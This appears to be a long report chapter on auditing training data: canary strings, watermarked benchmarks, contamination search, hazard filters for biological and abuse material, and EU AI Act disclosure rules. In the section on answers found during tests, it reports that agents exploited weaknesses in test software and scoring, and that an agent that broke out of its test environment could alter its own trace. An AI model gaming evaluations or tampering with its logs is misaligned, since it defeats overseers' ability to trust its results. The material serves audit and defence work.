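However the model ranks the N strings, at most *k* of them can hold the top *k* ranks. The author chose the published string at random, without regard to the model, so the chance that it is one of them is at most *k*/N. The auditor does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

The proof requires the string to be drawn at random, so that an author can't pick a memorable string and compare it with dull ones. It also requires that publishing the string leave the rest of the training data unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding random-looking text in a page's HTML, where only crawlers are likely to read it, but most developers' text extraction would probably discard it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025)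 uses invisible marks within the text for the same purpose.

The BIG-bench string no longer meets the second condition, because people have copied it into other pages. A model could rank it first after training on those copies but not on the benchmark itself.

The auditor also has to count every test. At a threshold of 0.01, about two in every 200 clean models will fail by chance.

The test requires the model's token probabilities, from which the auditor computes the loss. Anyone can run it on an open model, but if a commercial service returns only text, the developer would have to run the test or give the auditor access. A middling rank doesn't show that the string was absent from the training data, since training on it once may have had no measurable effect on the model.

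### Watermarking the questions

A canary string is easy to delete because it is separate from the benchmark questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) instead spreads a watermark through the wording of the questions.

The benchmark's creator has a language model rephrase every question before release. At each token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a random half of the vocabulary as "green", and the software makes those tokens more likely. The rephrased question reads normally but contains more green tokens than expected by chance. One rephrased science question was 73% green.

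A model that trains on these questions picks up some of the same bias. To detect it, the auditor feeds the questions to the model and checks, at each position, whether the model's top prediction for the next token is green. A clean model should pick green about half the time. The software scores each combination of context and prediction only once, so that repeated phrases don't count as independent evidence, and a standard binomial test converts the total into a p-value.

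Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They inserted three watermarked benchmarks into the training data 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. Each cell below gives the p-value, followed by the accuracy gain in percentage points.

| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5; no gain | 0.5; no gain | 0.13; no gain |
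| 4 | 0.001; +4.3 | 0.06; +3.1 | 0.000002; +5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000003; +9.5 | 0.00003; +9.9 | below 10⁻¹²; +10.2 |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹²; +18.2 | below 10⁻¹²; +24.9 | below 10⁻¹²; +23.5 |

Detection was strongest for the MMLU questions, which had the most text, and weakest for ARC-Challenge, which had the least. It also tracked how much the leaked questions inflated scores. Smaller models needed more repetitions to gain about 6 points on MMLU, but at that gain the p-values for all three model sizes were around 0.00001. This can help an auditor decide whether to accept a score.

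The experiment didn't test leaks of only one or two copies of a benchmark, which may be the most common kind of accidental leak. It also used little training data by commercial standards. Four copies of the three benchmarks, about 2 million tokens in total, made up 0.02% of the training text. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, the same copies would make up a thousandth of that share, and Sander and colleagues say detection depends partly on this proportion.

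The p-value is the probability that a clean model would produce a count at least as high as the one observed. Sander and colleagues wrongly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. If an auditor tests 10,000 models, of which 10 are contaminated, and flags every model with a p-value below 0.001, about 10 clean models will be flagged along with the contaminated ones, so around half of the flags will be wrong.

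Rephrasing also has drawbacks. Llama models scored about the same on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy, and ranked in the same order. But rephrasing the MMLU questions raised the smallest model's score from 38% to 42%, with or without the watermark, and some mathematics questions stopped making sense. The author therefore has to check the questions again before release. The auditor then needs the secret key and access to the model's predictions, or a developer willing to run the test. Watermarking doesn't help with the copies of ARC and MMLU already in circulation.

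### Searching the data for the questions

An auditor who has the training data can search it directly for test questions, usually by looking for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a question. A common choice for *n* is 13, which is long enough that ordinary phrases rarely match.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for benchmark material and found 132 puzzles from the Winograd test, in a different format from the one used in the test. Five language-modelling benchmarks were almost entirely in the data, so OpenAI didn't report scores for them. Some apparent solutions to a word-reversal test were false alarms, because they were palindromes such as "kayak".

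A second check can remove some false alarms. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) first looked for a shared 13-gram, then rejected a document only if at least 60% of the tokens matched in order. This removed 23 documents: 11 that overlapped with ARC-Challenge, 6 with HellaSwag and 6 with PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Li calls the result "not a proof of zero contamination". The search covered only the last 3 billion tokens of pretraining, and the 10 billion before that had only quality and length filters.

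Paraphrasing hides a test question from this kind of search, just as it hides a copied article. Take this question:

- Maria buys three notebooks at two dollars each and pays with a ten dollar note. How much change does she get?

A training document might instead contain:

- How much money is left from a $10 bill after Maria has paid for three $2 notebooks?

The longest run of words the two questions share is "how much", but a model that learned the answer to one would be more likely to get the other right. Braun cites earlier experiments in which n-gram checks missed paraphrased questions that still raised scores.

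*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies this problem in realistic training data. An author's summary, *New paper on a long-shot I've been obsessed with for a year*, describes the work as preliminary and reports that training on duplicates of test questions raised scores by 22 percentage points on MuSR (reasoning about short stories), 17 on MBPP (short programming problems) and 12 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Reworded duplicates were as effective as exact copies on MuSR, but less effective on the other two. The researchers guess that for any given test question, about 4 in 10,000 training documents are strong duplicates in meaning.

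Software that compares meanings can find many reworded benchmark questions, but two textbooks may pose nearly the same problem without either having copied a benchmark. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats reworded questions as contamination but acknowledges that researchers disagree about this, because recall is hard to separate from reasoning.

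Auditors should search the final training mix as well as the raw crawl, because quality filters can concentrate leaked questions. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. One popular classifier put the benchmark documents near the top, but *Gaperon*'s own classifier did not. If a developer keeps only the top-ranked 5% of documents and all the leaked questions are among them, the questions' share of the data rises 20-fold.

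### Why unmarked text gives weak evidence

Near-copies can make membership inference unreliable on ordinary text, as the experiment with news stories showed, but Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. An auditor can't call a model's loss on an article suspiciously low without knowing what the loss would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. In the rank test, the 999 unpublished strings supply that comparison. An ordinary article has no equivalent, and retraining a large model without the article is far too expensive.

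Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each:

- **Articles published after the model's training data ends.** The model can't have seen them, but they also cover different events, so the model may find them harder for that reason alone.
- **Articles from just before and just after that date.** These are more alike, but developers' cutoff dates are unreliable, and the source may have been crawled months earlier.
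- **Unpublished drafts of the same text.** A final version usually differs from its drafts in quality. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still prefer the published name, because it would have read so many other pages about Harry Potter.

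WikiMIA, a standard dataset for evaluating membership inference, compares older Wikipedia text with newer text. Braun found that a classifier could tell the two groups apart with about 85.5% accuracy without using the language model. A membership test could therefore score well on WikiMIA by picking up the difference in dates, without detecting any memorisation.

Tests for benchmark leakage lose most of their apparent success when the comparison is fair. Braun cites a test based on a model's internal activations. It scored 54.0 on benchmark questions inserted into the training data once and 51.9 on those inserted twice, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

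Braun's own method did no better on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had seen PIQA questions 7 or 50 times. One of the four tests gave p = 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline. These results don't rule out a trace, since a different test might find one.

The best replies to Zhang and colleagues avoid judging texts one at a time. One approach adds up weak signals across a whole dataset, which can succeed where individual tests fail, but it still needs a comparison set from the same source. A benchmark's author can provide one by setting aside a random portion of the questions before release, as Braun recommends.

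Another detection method uses the order of the questions. If the benchmark's author shuffled them before publication, the published order serves as a random watermark. A model that assigns this order a higher probability than other shuffles was probably trained on the file. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) notes that this test depends on the initial shuffle. The test can work on old shuffled benchmarks that have no canary, but it misses questions that leaked one at a time.

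Auditors who can only query a model can compare its scores on old and new questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) says OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and said there was no contamination. Others later found that the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones. This is a small sample, and the newer problems may be harder. A team that wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, avoided much of this problem and still found that many models scored markedly lower on the new questions. Even then, Braun argues, a gap could mean that a model had adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions.

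Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim recall as the exception. If a short prompt makes a model produce several sentences of distinctive text, chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Deleting the mark and planting it elsewhere

A developer who wants to train on a marked benchmark can delete the canary string with one search-and-replace command and keep the questions. A filter that looks for the string will then miss them, and the trained model will have no string to reproduce. Chen and colleagues conclude that canaries can't stop a developer from deliberately leaking test data. The string can also be lost innocently, when someone posts a few questions on a forum without it.

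Combining methods makes evasion harder. Overlap matching finds questions whose canary string has been deleted, provided the auditor can see the training data. A watermark in the questions' wording also survives that deletion. A developer would have to rephrase the questions again to remove it, and Sander and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken the signal. They also note that a developer could evade their test by training the model only to produce the answers, so that it never learns to predict the questions' wording. A watermark in the answers might catch this, but many answers are too short to hold one.

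False alarms are just as easy to create, because anyone can copy a public canary string onto thousands of web pages. A model trained on those pages may reproduce the string, and its developer will then appear to have trained on a benchmark it never used. Planting the string can also cause developers who filter for it to remove unrelated text. If someone pastes it into the comments under a news article, a developer that drops every page containing the string will lose the article.

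Giving each file its own canary string would help. If a benchmark has 200 files and a model recognises the strings from 150 of them, it is unlikely to have picked them up from a stray blog post. A saboteur could still copy all 200 strings, but an auditor could search the web for the copies.

Benchmark authors could cheat too, for example to discredit a rival's model. In the rank test, an author could choose 999 comparison strings after the model is released, picking ones to which it assigns low probability. To rule this out, the author can publish a cryptographic hash of the full list along with the benchmark. The hash fixes the list without revealing the unused strings.

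### Answers found during the test

None of these methods addresses a model that looks up the answers during the test. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's repository, a forum discussion or a published solution, which could make its score meaningless even if its training data contained no benchmark material.

Fresh questions protect against training leakage because a model can't have trained on questions written after its data was collected. They offer much less protection here because, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out, a benchmark can be acquired the same day it is generated.

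Canaries can help if the organisers put them where the agent has no reason to look. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random values throughout the test environment. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has reached something off limits, and its score can't be trusted. The organisers could put one value in the answer file and another in the scoring script to learn which the agent opened. They should also generate new values for each run, because a model might reproduce an old value it saw in training.

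The risk goes beyond web searches. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* cites an audit in which researchers gave agents instructions that encouraged cheating. The agents systematically found and exploited weaknesses in the test software, configuration files and scoring.

A canary planted in an answer file exposes only an agent that repeats it, and an agent can read the file and use the answer without doing so. The organisers therefore also need a record of every file the agent opened and every page it requested. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends keeping this record separate from the agent's own transcript, because a system that has broken out of its test environment can alter its own trace.

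## Checking for hazardous material

Benchmark authors can plant canary strings in their questions, but most hazardous documents carry no mark. The permission signals on web pages can't identify these documents, because the IETF's draft vocabulary, Cloudflare's signals, TDMRep, RSL and the CAWG assertion all deal with permission or payment and have no term for danger. A publisher could write a warning on its TDMRep policy page or in the text field of a CAWG assertion, but software wouldn't recognise it as a warning.

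An auditor who relied on these signals to find hazardous material would miss some of it and flag some safe material. A weapons-relevant paper under a CC BY licence would look harmless, and a recipe site whose hosting platform refuses AI training by default would look restricted.

Suppose a dataset of one million pages includes 100 hazardous ones, and 5% of all pages carry a refusal. If refusals are as common on hazardous pages as on the rest, an auditor who reads all 50,000 pages with refusals will find about five hazardous ones, as many as in a random sample of the same size. If refusals of AI crawlers are less common on hazardous sites than on reputable ones, as is the case for misinformation sites, the auditor will find fewer than in a random sample.

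A few labels outside these protocols do carry information about hazards, though each covers a narrow field.

### Species labels in genetic databases

A laboratory that deposits a genetic sequence in a public database names the organism it came from. Curators of the NCBI Taxonomy, a US government reference list, place each organism in a tree of life, so software can find every sequence from a virus.

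Developers of biological models use such information to leave dangerous groups out of their training data. The best-known case is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The paper also reports that the model predicted the genomes of those viruses poorly, and that its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses.

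Outsiders can check the exclusion directly because the training data is public. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), people have downloaded the data more than 48,000 times. Few developers allow this, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what models have learned from inaccessible datasets.

A filter that relies on taxonomic labels can miss proteins that closely resemble viral ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered a database of about 49.5 million protein sequences, of which 0.88% were labelled as viral. When they also removed proteins that closely resembled viral ones, the share removed rose to 4.77%. Most of the additional proteins came from other organisms, so their labels were correct.

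A species name alone isn't enough to identify a dangerous virus, so Maiwald and colleagues combined the taxonomy with a database of which viruses infect which hosts and with official lists of controlled pathogens. The software failed to match nine entries on those lists to the taxonomy, and matched one incorrectly. Three viruses that cause disease in people had no human host on record. The researchers corrected these errors by hand, but an auditor who ran the same software without the corrections would have missed some listed pathogens. The auditor also needs the version of the taxonomy that the developer used, because curators keep revising it.

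If the training data is secret, an auditor can test whether the model performs poorly on viral prediction tests. But a low score may only mean that the model is weak, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if no viral data had been excluded from its training. They therefore trained protein models with and without viral data. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, filtering out viral data lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 across 31 viral tests. One family of viruses accounted for most of this drop, while scores for two others, with 14 tests between them, hardly changed. A low average therefore doesn't show that the filter worked for the family an auditor is worried about.

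Another approach is to look for training sequences in the model's output. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) recovered long stretches of Evo 2's training data this way, though only 85 of 888 candidate groups of outputs matched. As with text, failing to find a sequence this way doesn't show that it was left out of the training data.

An auditor who checks only the original training data also learns little about modified copies of a model. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The auditor would need the fine-tuning data as well.

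### Access tiers for pathogen data

Species labels describe where a sequence came from, and say nothing about experiments that measured how a virus spreads or escapes immunity. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose labelling data by what an AI model could learn from it. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) come with increasingly strict access controls:

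| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families likely to cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
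| BDL-4 | Enhanced traits of viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

A project's lead scientist would assign the level before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which the US Congress would have to create, would write the rules and handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal. The review matters because scientists have less work to do at a low level, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider complete self-regulation inappropriate for these risks.

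The proposal applies only to newly created data, so it would not cover pathogen data that is already public. For new data, it could give auditors unusually good evidence. At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data, and the environment would record what they did. At lower levels, the data provider would log who accessed a dataset and when. An auditor could compare these logs with a developer's list of sources. Providers could also expose misuse by planting decoy records, which work much like canary strings.

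The logs would miss a copy that an authorised user leaked. Watermarks could help trace one, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that current watermarks do not reliably survive edits, and that future ones must be hard to use to frame someone else.

The levels could also rank the danger of data incorrectly. They treat laboratory measurements of a virus's behaviour as riskier than its sequence alone, yet several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If these models keep improving, BDL-1 data will be riskier than its label suggests. Levels could change over time too, since the proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. An auditor would then need to know which level applied on the day the developer obtained the data.

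### Hash lists and LAION-5B

Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. Analysts view a reported image, confirm that it is illegal and add its hash to the list. Many lists use hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, that still match after small changes to an image.

These lists were central to the best-known discovery of illegal material in a training set. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, contained more than five billion links to images, with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to child abuse images. He selected likely entries using a classifier's scores and checked them with PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of the entries.

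LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The new release did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

A hash list covers only images that an analyst has seen, so it misses new photographs and newly generated ones. Nobody knows what share of all abuse images the lists contain. Thiel partly made up for these gaps by also looking for images similar to known ones and by using classifiers, which can flag unfamiliar images but make more mistakes.

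In most countries, the law also bars auditors from possessing or viewing the images, but they can send hashes to a matching service and leave confirmation to an authorised organisation. In a dataset of links, a link that is dead during the audit may have worked when the developer downloaded the image, so the best evidence is a hash that the developer recorded at the time.

### Filtering by content

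For most hazardous text, no one has assigned a label of any kind, so developers have to judge the text itself. The most detailed public account is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They built a filter for biology related to weapons, using published papers that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. It has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A language model drew up the list from papers that experts had selected.
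2. A classifier reads the flagged documents and gives each a score. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, it removed every document the keyword search flagged. For others, it used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged, either throughout training or only in the final stage, which used 50 billion tokens. The table gives percentages. The hazard tests are versions of WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark on which guessing scores 25%.

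| Filter | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answer options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 8.42 / 9.36 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final stage | 8.42 / 4.96 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering had little effect on general ability, but it reduced hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing when the model couldn't see the answer options. Multiple-choice scores stayed higher, probably because the models could exploit clues in the options. In the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all answered 32% of the questions correctly without seeing them. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions from the multiple-choice test in the table. An auditor who used the original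 benchmark could wrongly conclude that hazardous papers had slipped through the filter.

An auditor should also turn off web search before testing a model. The filtered models did well on hazard questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a correct answer from a model with search access is weak evidence that its training data contained hazardous material.

Researchers disagree about how long the protection lasts. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, far more than earlier safeguards had. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if suitable data were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

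In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the dual-use material trained back in. An auditor would then have to establish which model the company's filter records describe.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous text in the training data and marks it with a special token. The model learns to refuse hazardous requests unless the token is present. If a developer kept the marked dataset, an auditor could count the passages that the developer's process had marked as hazardous, but the count would leave out any hazardous passages that the process had missed.

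### What an auditor can verify about a filter

Developers' public descriptions of their filters rarely give an auditor much to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for "harmful content", which a reader might take to include material on weapons, but the categories it lists are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

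An auditor with access to the developer's records can check three things: the rule, the logs and the error rate.

The rule includes the word list, the classifier and the threshold. Small changes to any of them can greatly change what the filter removes. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of final-stage documents removed fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. Both versions of the filter would fit the description "we filtered for biological hazards".

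The logs should show how many documents entered each stage and how many the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main training stage drew on about 410 million documents, so at a removal rate of 8.42%, the logs should list about 34.5 million removals. The auditor can rerun the filter on a random batch and compare the results with the logs. The auditor should also check which sources went through the filter, because a developer might screen its web pages but not the archives it bought or the synthetic text it generated.

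The error rate is the hardest to establish. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword search on documents they had set aside. It caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When they added web pages to the test, that share fell to 44%. The 98% is less reassuring than it looks, because the web pages came from documents the search had already flagged, so the test couldn't reveal hazardous pages that the search had missed.

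To find hazardous documents that the filter missed, an auditor has to sample the documents it kept. If an expert reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing hazardous, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept about 375 million documents, so as many as 110,000 hazardous ones could remain. The auditor can do better by sampling more heavily where hazards are likely, such as among scientific papers and documents that fell just short of the threshold for removal. Another option is to insert known test documents before filtering and count how many get through, much as *Gaperon* did with benchmark questions and quality filters.

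### Whether hazard labels would guide the wrong people

Adding a hazard field to the web's existing protocols would probably be a poor way to help auditors. People who post dangerous instructions have little reason to label them, and may want models to learn them. Anyone who wanted to keep a harmless text out of training data could also label it dangerous.

A more accurate label would be more useful to auditors, but it would also help attackers find the material. With the higher threshold, the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 0.94% of the main training documents. A published list of those documents would let an attacker skip more than 99% of the collection. It would also make data for fine-tuning easier to assemble, and O'Brien and colleagues consider the difficulty of assembling that data the main obstacle to undoing a filter.

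Researchers in this field already hold back some of what they find. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the documents they removed, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld both their models and their filtered data. According to *Mark, Don't Erase*, WMDP's creators removed sensitive details before publishing it. Child-protection organisations restrict access to their hash lists partly because distributors could use a public list to test which of their files would escape detection. A public list of removed links would be worse because it would show people where to find the images themselves.

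Secrecy has drawbacks too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the dual use of alignment methods, argues that data filters can also be used for censorship, and that keyword lists and blocked domains are well suited to removing particular facts or historical events. If a developer keeps its whole rule secret, outsiders can't tell whether a filter described as a biosecurity measure works, or whether it also removes political material.

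More specific labels need more confidentiality. Species names and official lists of controlled pathogens are already public, so publishing a list of excluded virus families reveals little. A list of particular papers, passages or links reveals much more. A developer could publish the categories it filters, the share of documents removed and the measured error rates. It could show the word list and samples of removed text only to a vetted auditor at the developer's offices. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the word list before training starts, as a benchmark author can for unused canary strings. The auditor could then confirm that the list hasn't changed and check it for terms unrelated to the stated hazard.

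## What developers must disclose and regulators can demand

Developers largely decide how much to reveal about their training data, but the European Union has made some disclosures compulsory. Its AI Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, on the EU market. These developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)), and publish a summary of their training data (Article 53(1)(d)). Both duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to enforce both duties a year later.

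### The duty to respect opt-outs

Under Article 53(1)(c), a developer's policy must provide for identifying and complying with reservations made under Article 4(3) of the EU copyright directive. The article names no particular signal. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show compliance, is more specific. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* describes what signatories promise on this point, in Measure 1.3 of the Code:

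- Their crawlers will respect robots.txt, and any later version of it that the IETF shows to be workable.
- They will comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that an EU process has identified.

The robots.txt promise applies to crawlers, so it doesn't directly cover pages that a signatory gets from Common Crawl or a data vendor. It probably doesn't cover Kelley's shared training token either, because the current protocol doesn't define it and the IETF hasn't adopted the draft. A company that has announced support for the token has made a separate promise, and an auditor can check the company's conduct against it.

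The AI Office also supervises developers that haven't signed the Code, but an auditor has less to check them against because only the Act's general wording applies to them.

### The missing list of protocols

The promise to follow other protocols depends partly on a list that the Commission set out to compile. Inside Privacy's *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions* reports that the Commission began consulting on 1 December 2025. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission planned to publish the agreed protocols and review them at least every two years.

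CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes strong disagreement in the consultation, which evaluated seven protocols. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a tech-industry commentary, reports that a June 2026 workshop also ended in disagreement and that the Commission postponed the next one. In October, Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still "no agreed standard". No list seems to have appeared by early December.

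The Disruptive Competition Project argues that only robots.txt is mature enough to be mandatory. It objects to TDMRep partly because a reservation can contradict a robots.txt rule that lets GPTBot in, and because crawlers can't act on its licence policies at web scale. It also objects to the CAWG assertion for images, arguing that platforms strip metadata and that attaching identities to files could endanger journalists and dissidents. Many of these weaknesses are real. But in claiming that TDMRep's location-based rules add nothing to robots.txt, the Project overlooks TDMRep's marks inside PDFs and e-books, which stay with a file after it leaves the publisher's site.

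A registry could avoid some of these problems. The Commission has funded a study of a registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found such technology could help creators opt out even when others share, reformat or rename their content. Like the ISCC codes described earlier, a fingerprint would identify the work but not the particular copy.

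Without a list, an auditor who finds a TDMRep reservation on a page in a training set can't be certain that the Code required a signatory to obey it. The reservation may still be valid under copyright law, so the auditor should report compliance with the Code and validity under copyright law separately.

### The LAION ruling

A German court has explained in more detail than most what makes a reservation valid. In *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, Hamburg's appeal court, announced that it had ruled against a photographer who sued LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an image agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. The court held that this was text and data mining, so LAION needed no permission unless there was a valid reservation.

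The agency's website did prohibit automated access. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's account, quotes a term against using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site. The wording appeared in the terms of use and in the site's source code, so software could copy it. The court decided that this wasn't enough, because software must also be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the content automatically. The photographer hadn't shown that software could do this in 2021, and the court noted that generative AI systems that could understand text in this way came out only in late 2022.

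This test depends on the technology available when the developer made the copy. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on similar facts from 2025, when language models could read ordinary terms of use. An auditor therefore needs the date of the copy as well as the wording of the refusal. Validity can also depend on the country. Keller describes a Danish ruling under which a scraping ban in a public web page's data policy could count as a valid reservation, and a Dutch ruling that required a reservation to be detectable and processable by automated systems.

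The Hamburg court also divided the burden of proof. According to CMS, anyone who relies on the mining exception must prove that there was no valid reservation, but the rightholder must first explain what the reservation was and how it was machine-readable. A dated copy of the site's signals could help either side.

The ruling is also relevant to refusals that a platform sets for its users. The court treated the agency's reservation as the photographer's own, because he had used the agency to distribute his pictures and so accepted its terms. The same reasoning might apply to a shop owner who accepts a platform's preselected refusal. However, the case concerned a contract with an agency, not a default setting, and it is of little help to a writer whose work someone else posted without permission.

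The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Even a valid reservation might not have changed the outcome, because the Hamburg court found that LAION could also rely on the exception for scientific research.

### The training summary, field by field

Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but developers don't have to report pages that a model only looks up while answering.

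| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data size | Model name, launch date, latest month of data collection, a broad size range | Exact size and mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Sellers and titles |
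| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known, and otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, dates, types of site, top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, and which services it came from | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | Names or descriptions of the models that produced it | Individual source pages |
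| Processing | Opt-out protocols honoured, and measures against illegal content | Detailed filter settings |

The size ranges are wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that range could be trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of the same type, such as text or images. At most 33 text datasets can therefore qualify. A developer that trained on only part of a large dataset must describe how it selected that part.

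Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer crawled domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. Pages from Common Crawl don't count towards this list, because the form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

The rule for ranking domains is unclear. Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the 10% could apply to each type of content or to all types together, and that the form doesn't specify how to measure size. Suppose a developer crawls text from 900,000 sites and images from another 100,000. If it ranks each type separately, it lists 90,000 text sites and 10,000 image sites. If it ranks them together by file size, the image sites could take all 100,000 places. The list is supposed to be representative across types, which makes the second reading less plausible, but the form doesn't include a formula.

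Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that developers might present new versions as updates of older models to benefit from the extra time.

### What a reader could find out

A summary is most useful when readers can use it to find the data. In the earlier invented example, a university built a dataset containing a magazine's article, and a company trained on the dataset. If the dataset counts as large, the company must name and link to it, and the magazine can download it and search for the article. Finding the article would show that the company had it, but the company's filters may have removed it before training.

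If the company had used a Common Crawl snapshot directly and the summary specified which one, the magazine could look for its article there. A match would be weaker evidence that the article was used in training, since developers discard most of the archive.

If the company crawled the magazine's site itself, it has to list the magazine's domain only if the domain is in the top 10%. A listed domain shows that the company trained on something from the site, but not which pages. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightholders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain. A small publisher could find out this way, but developers don't have to answer.

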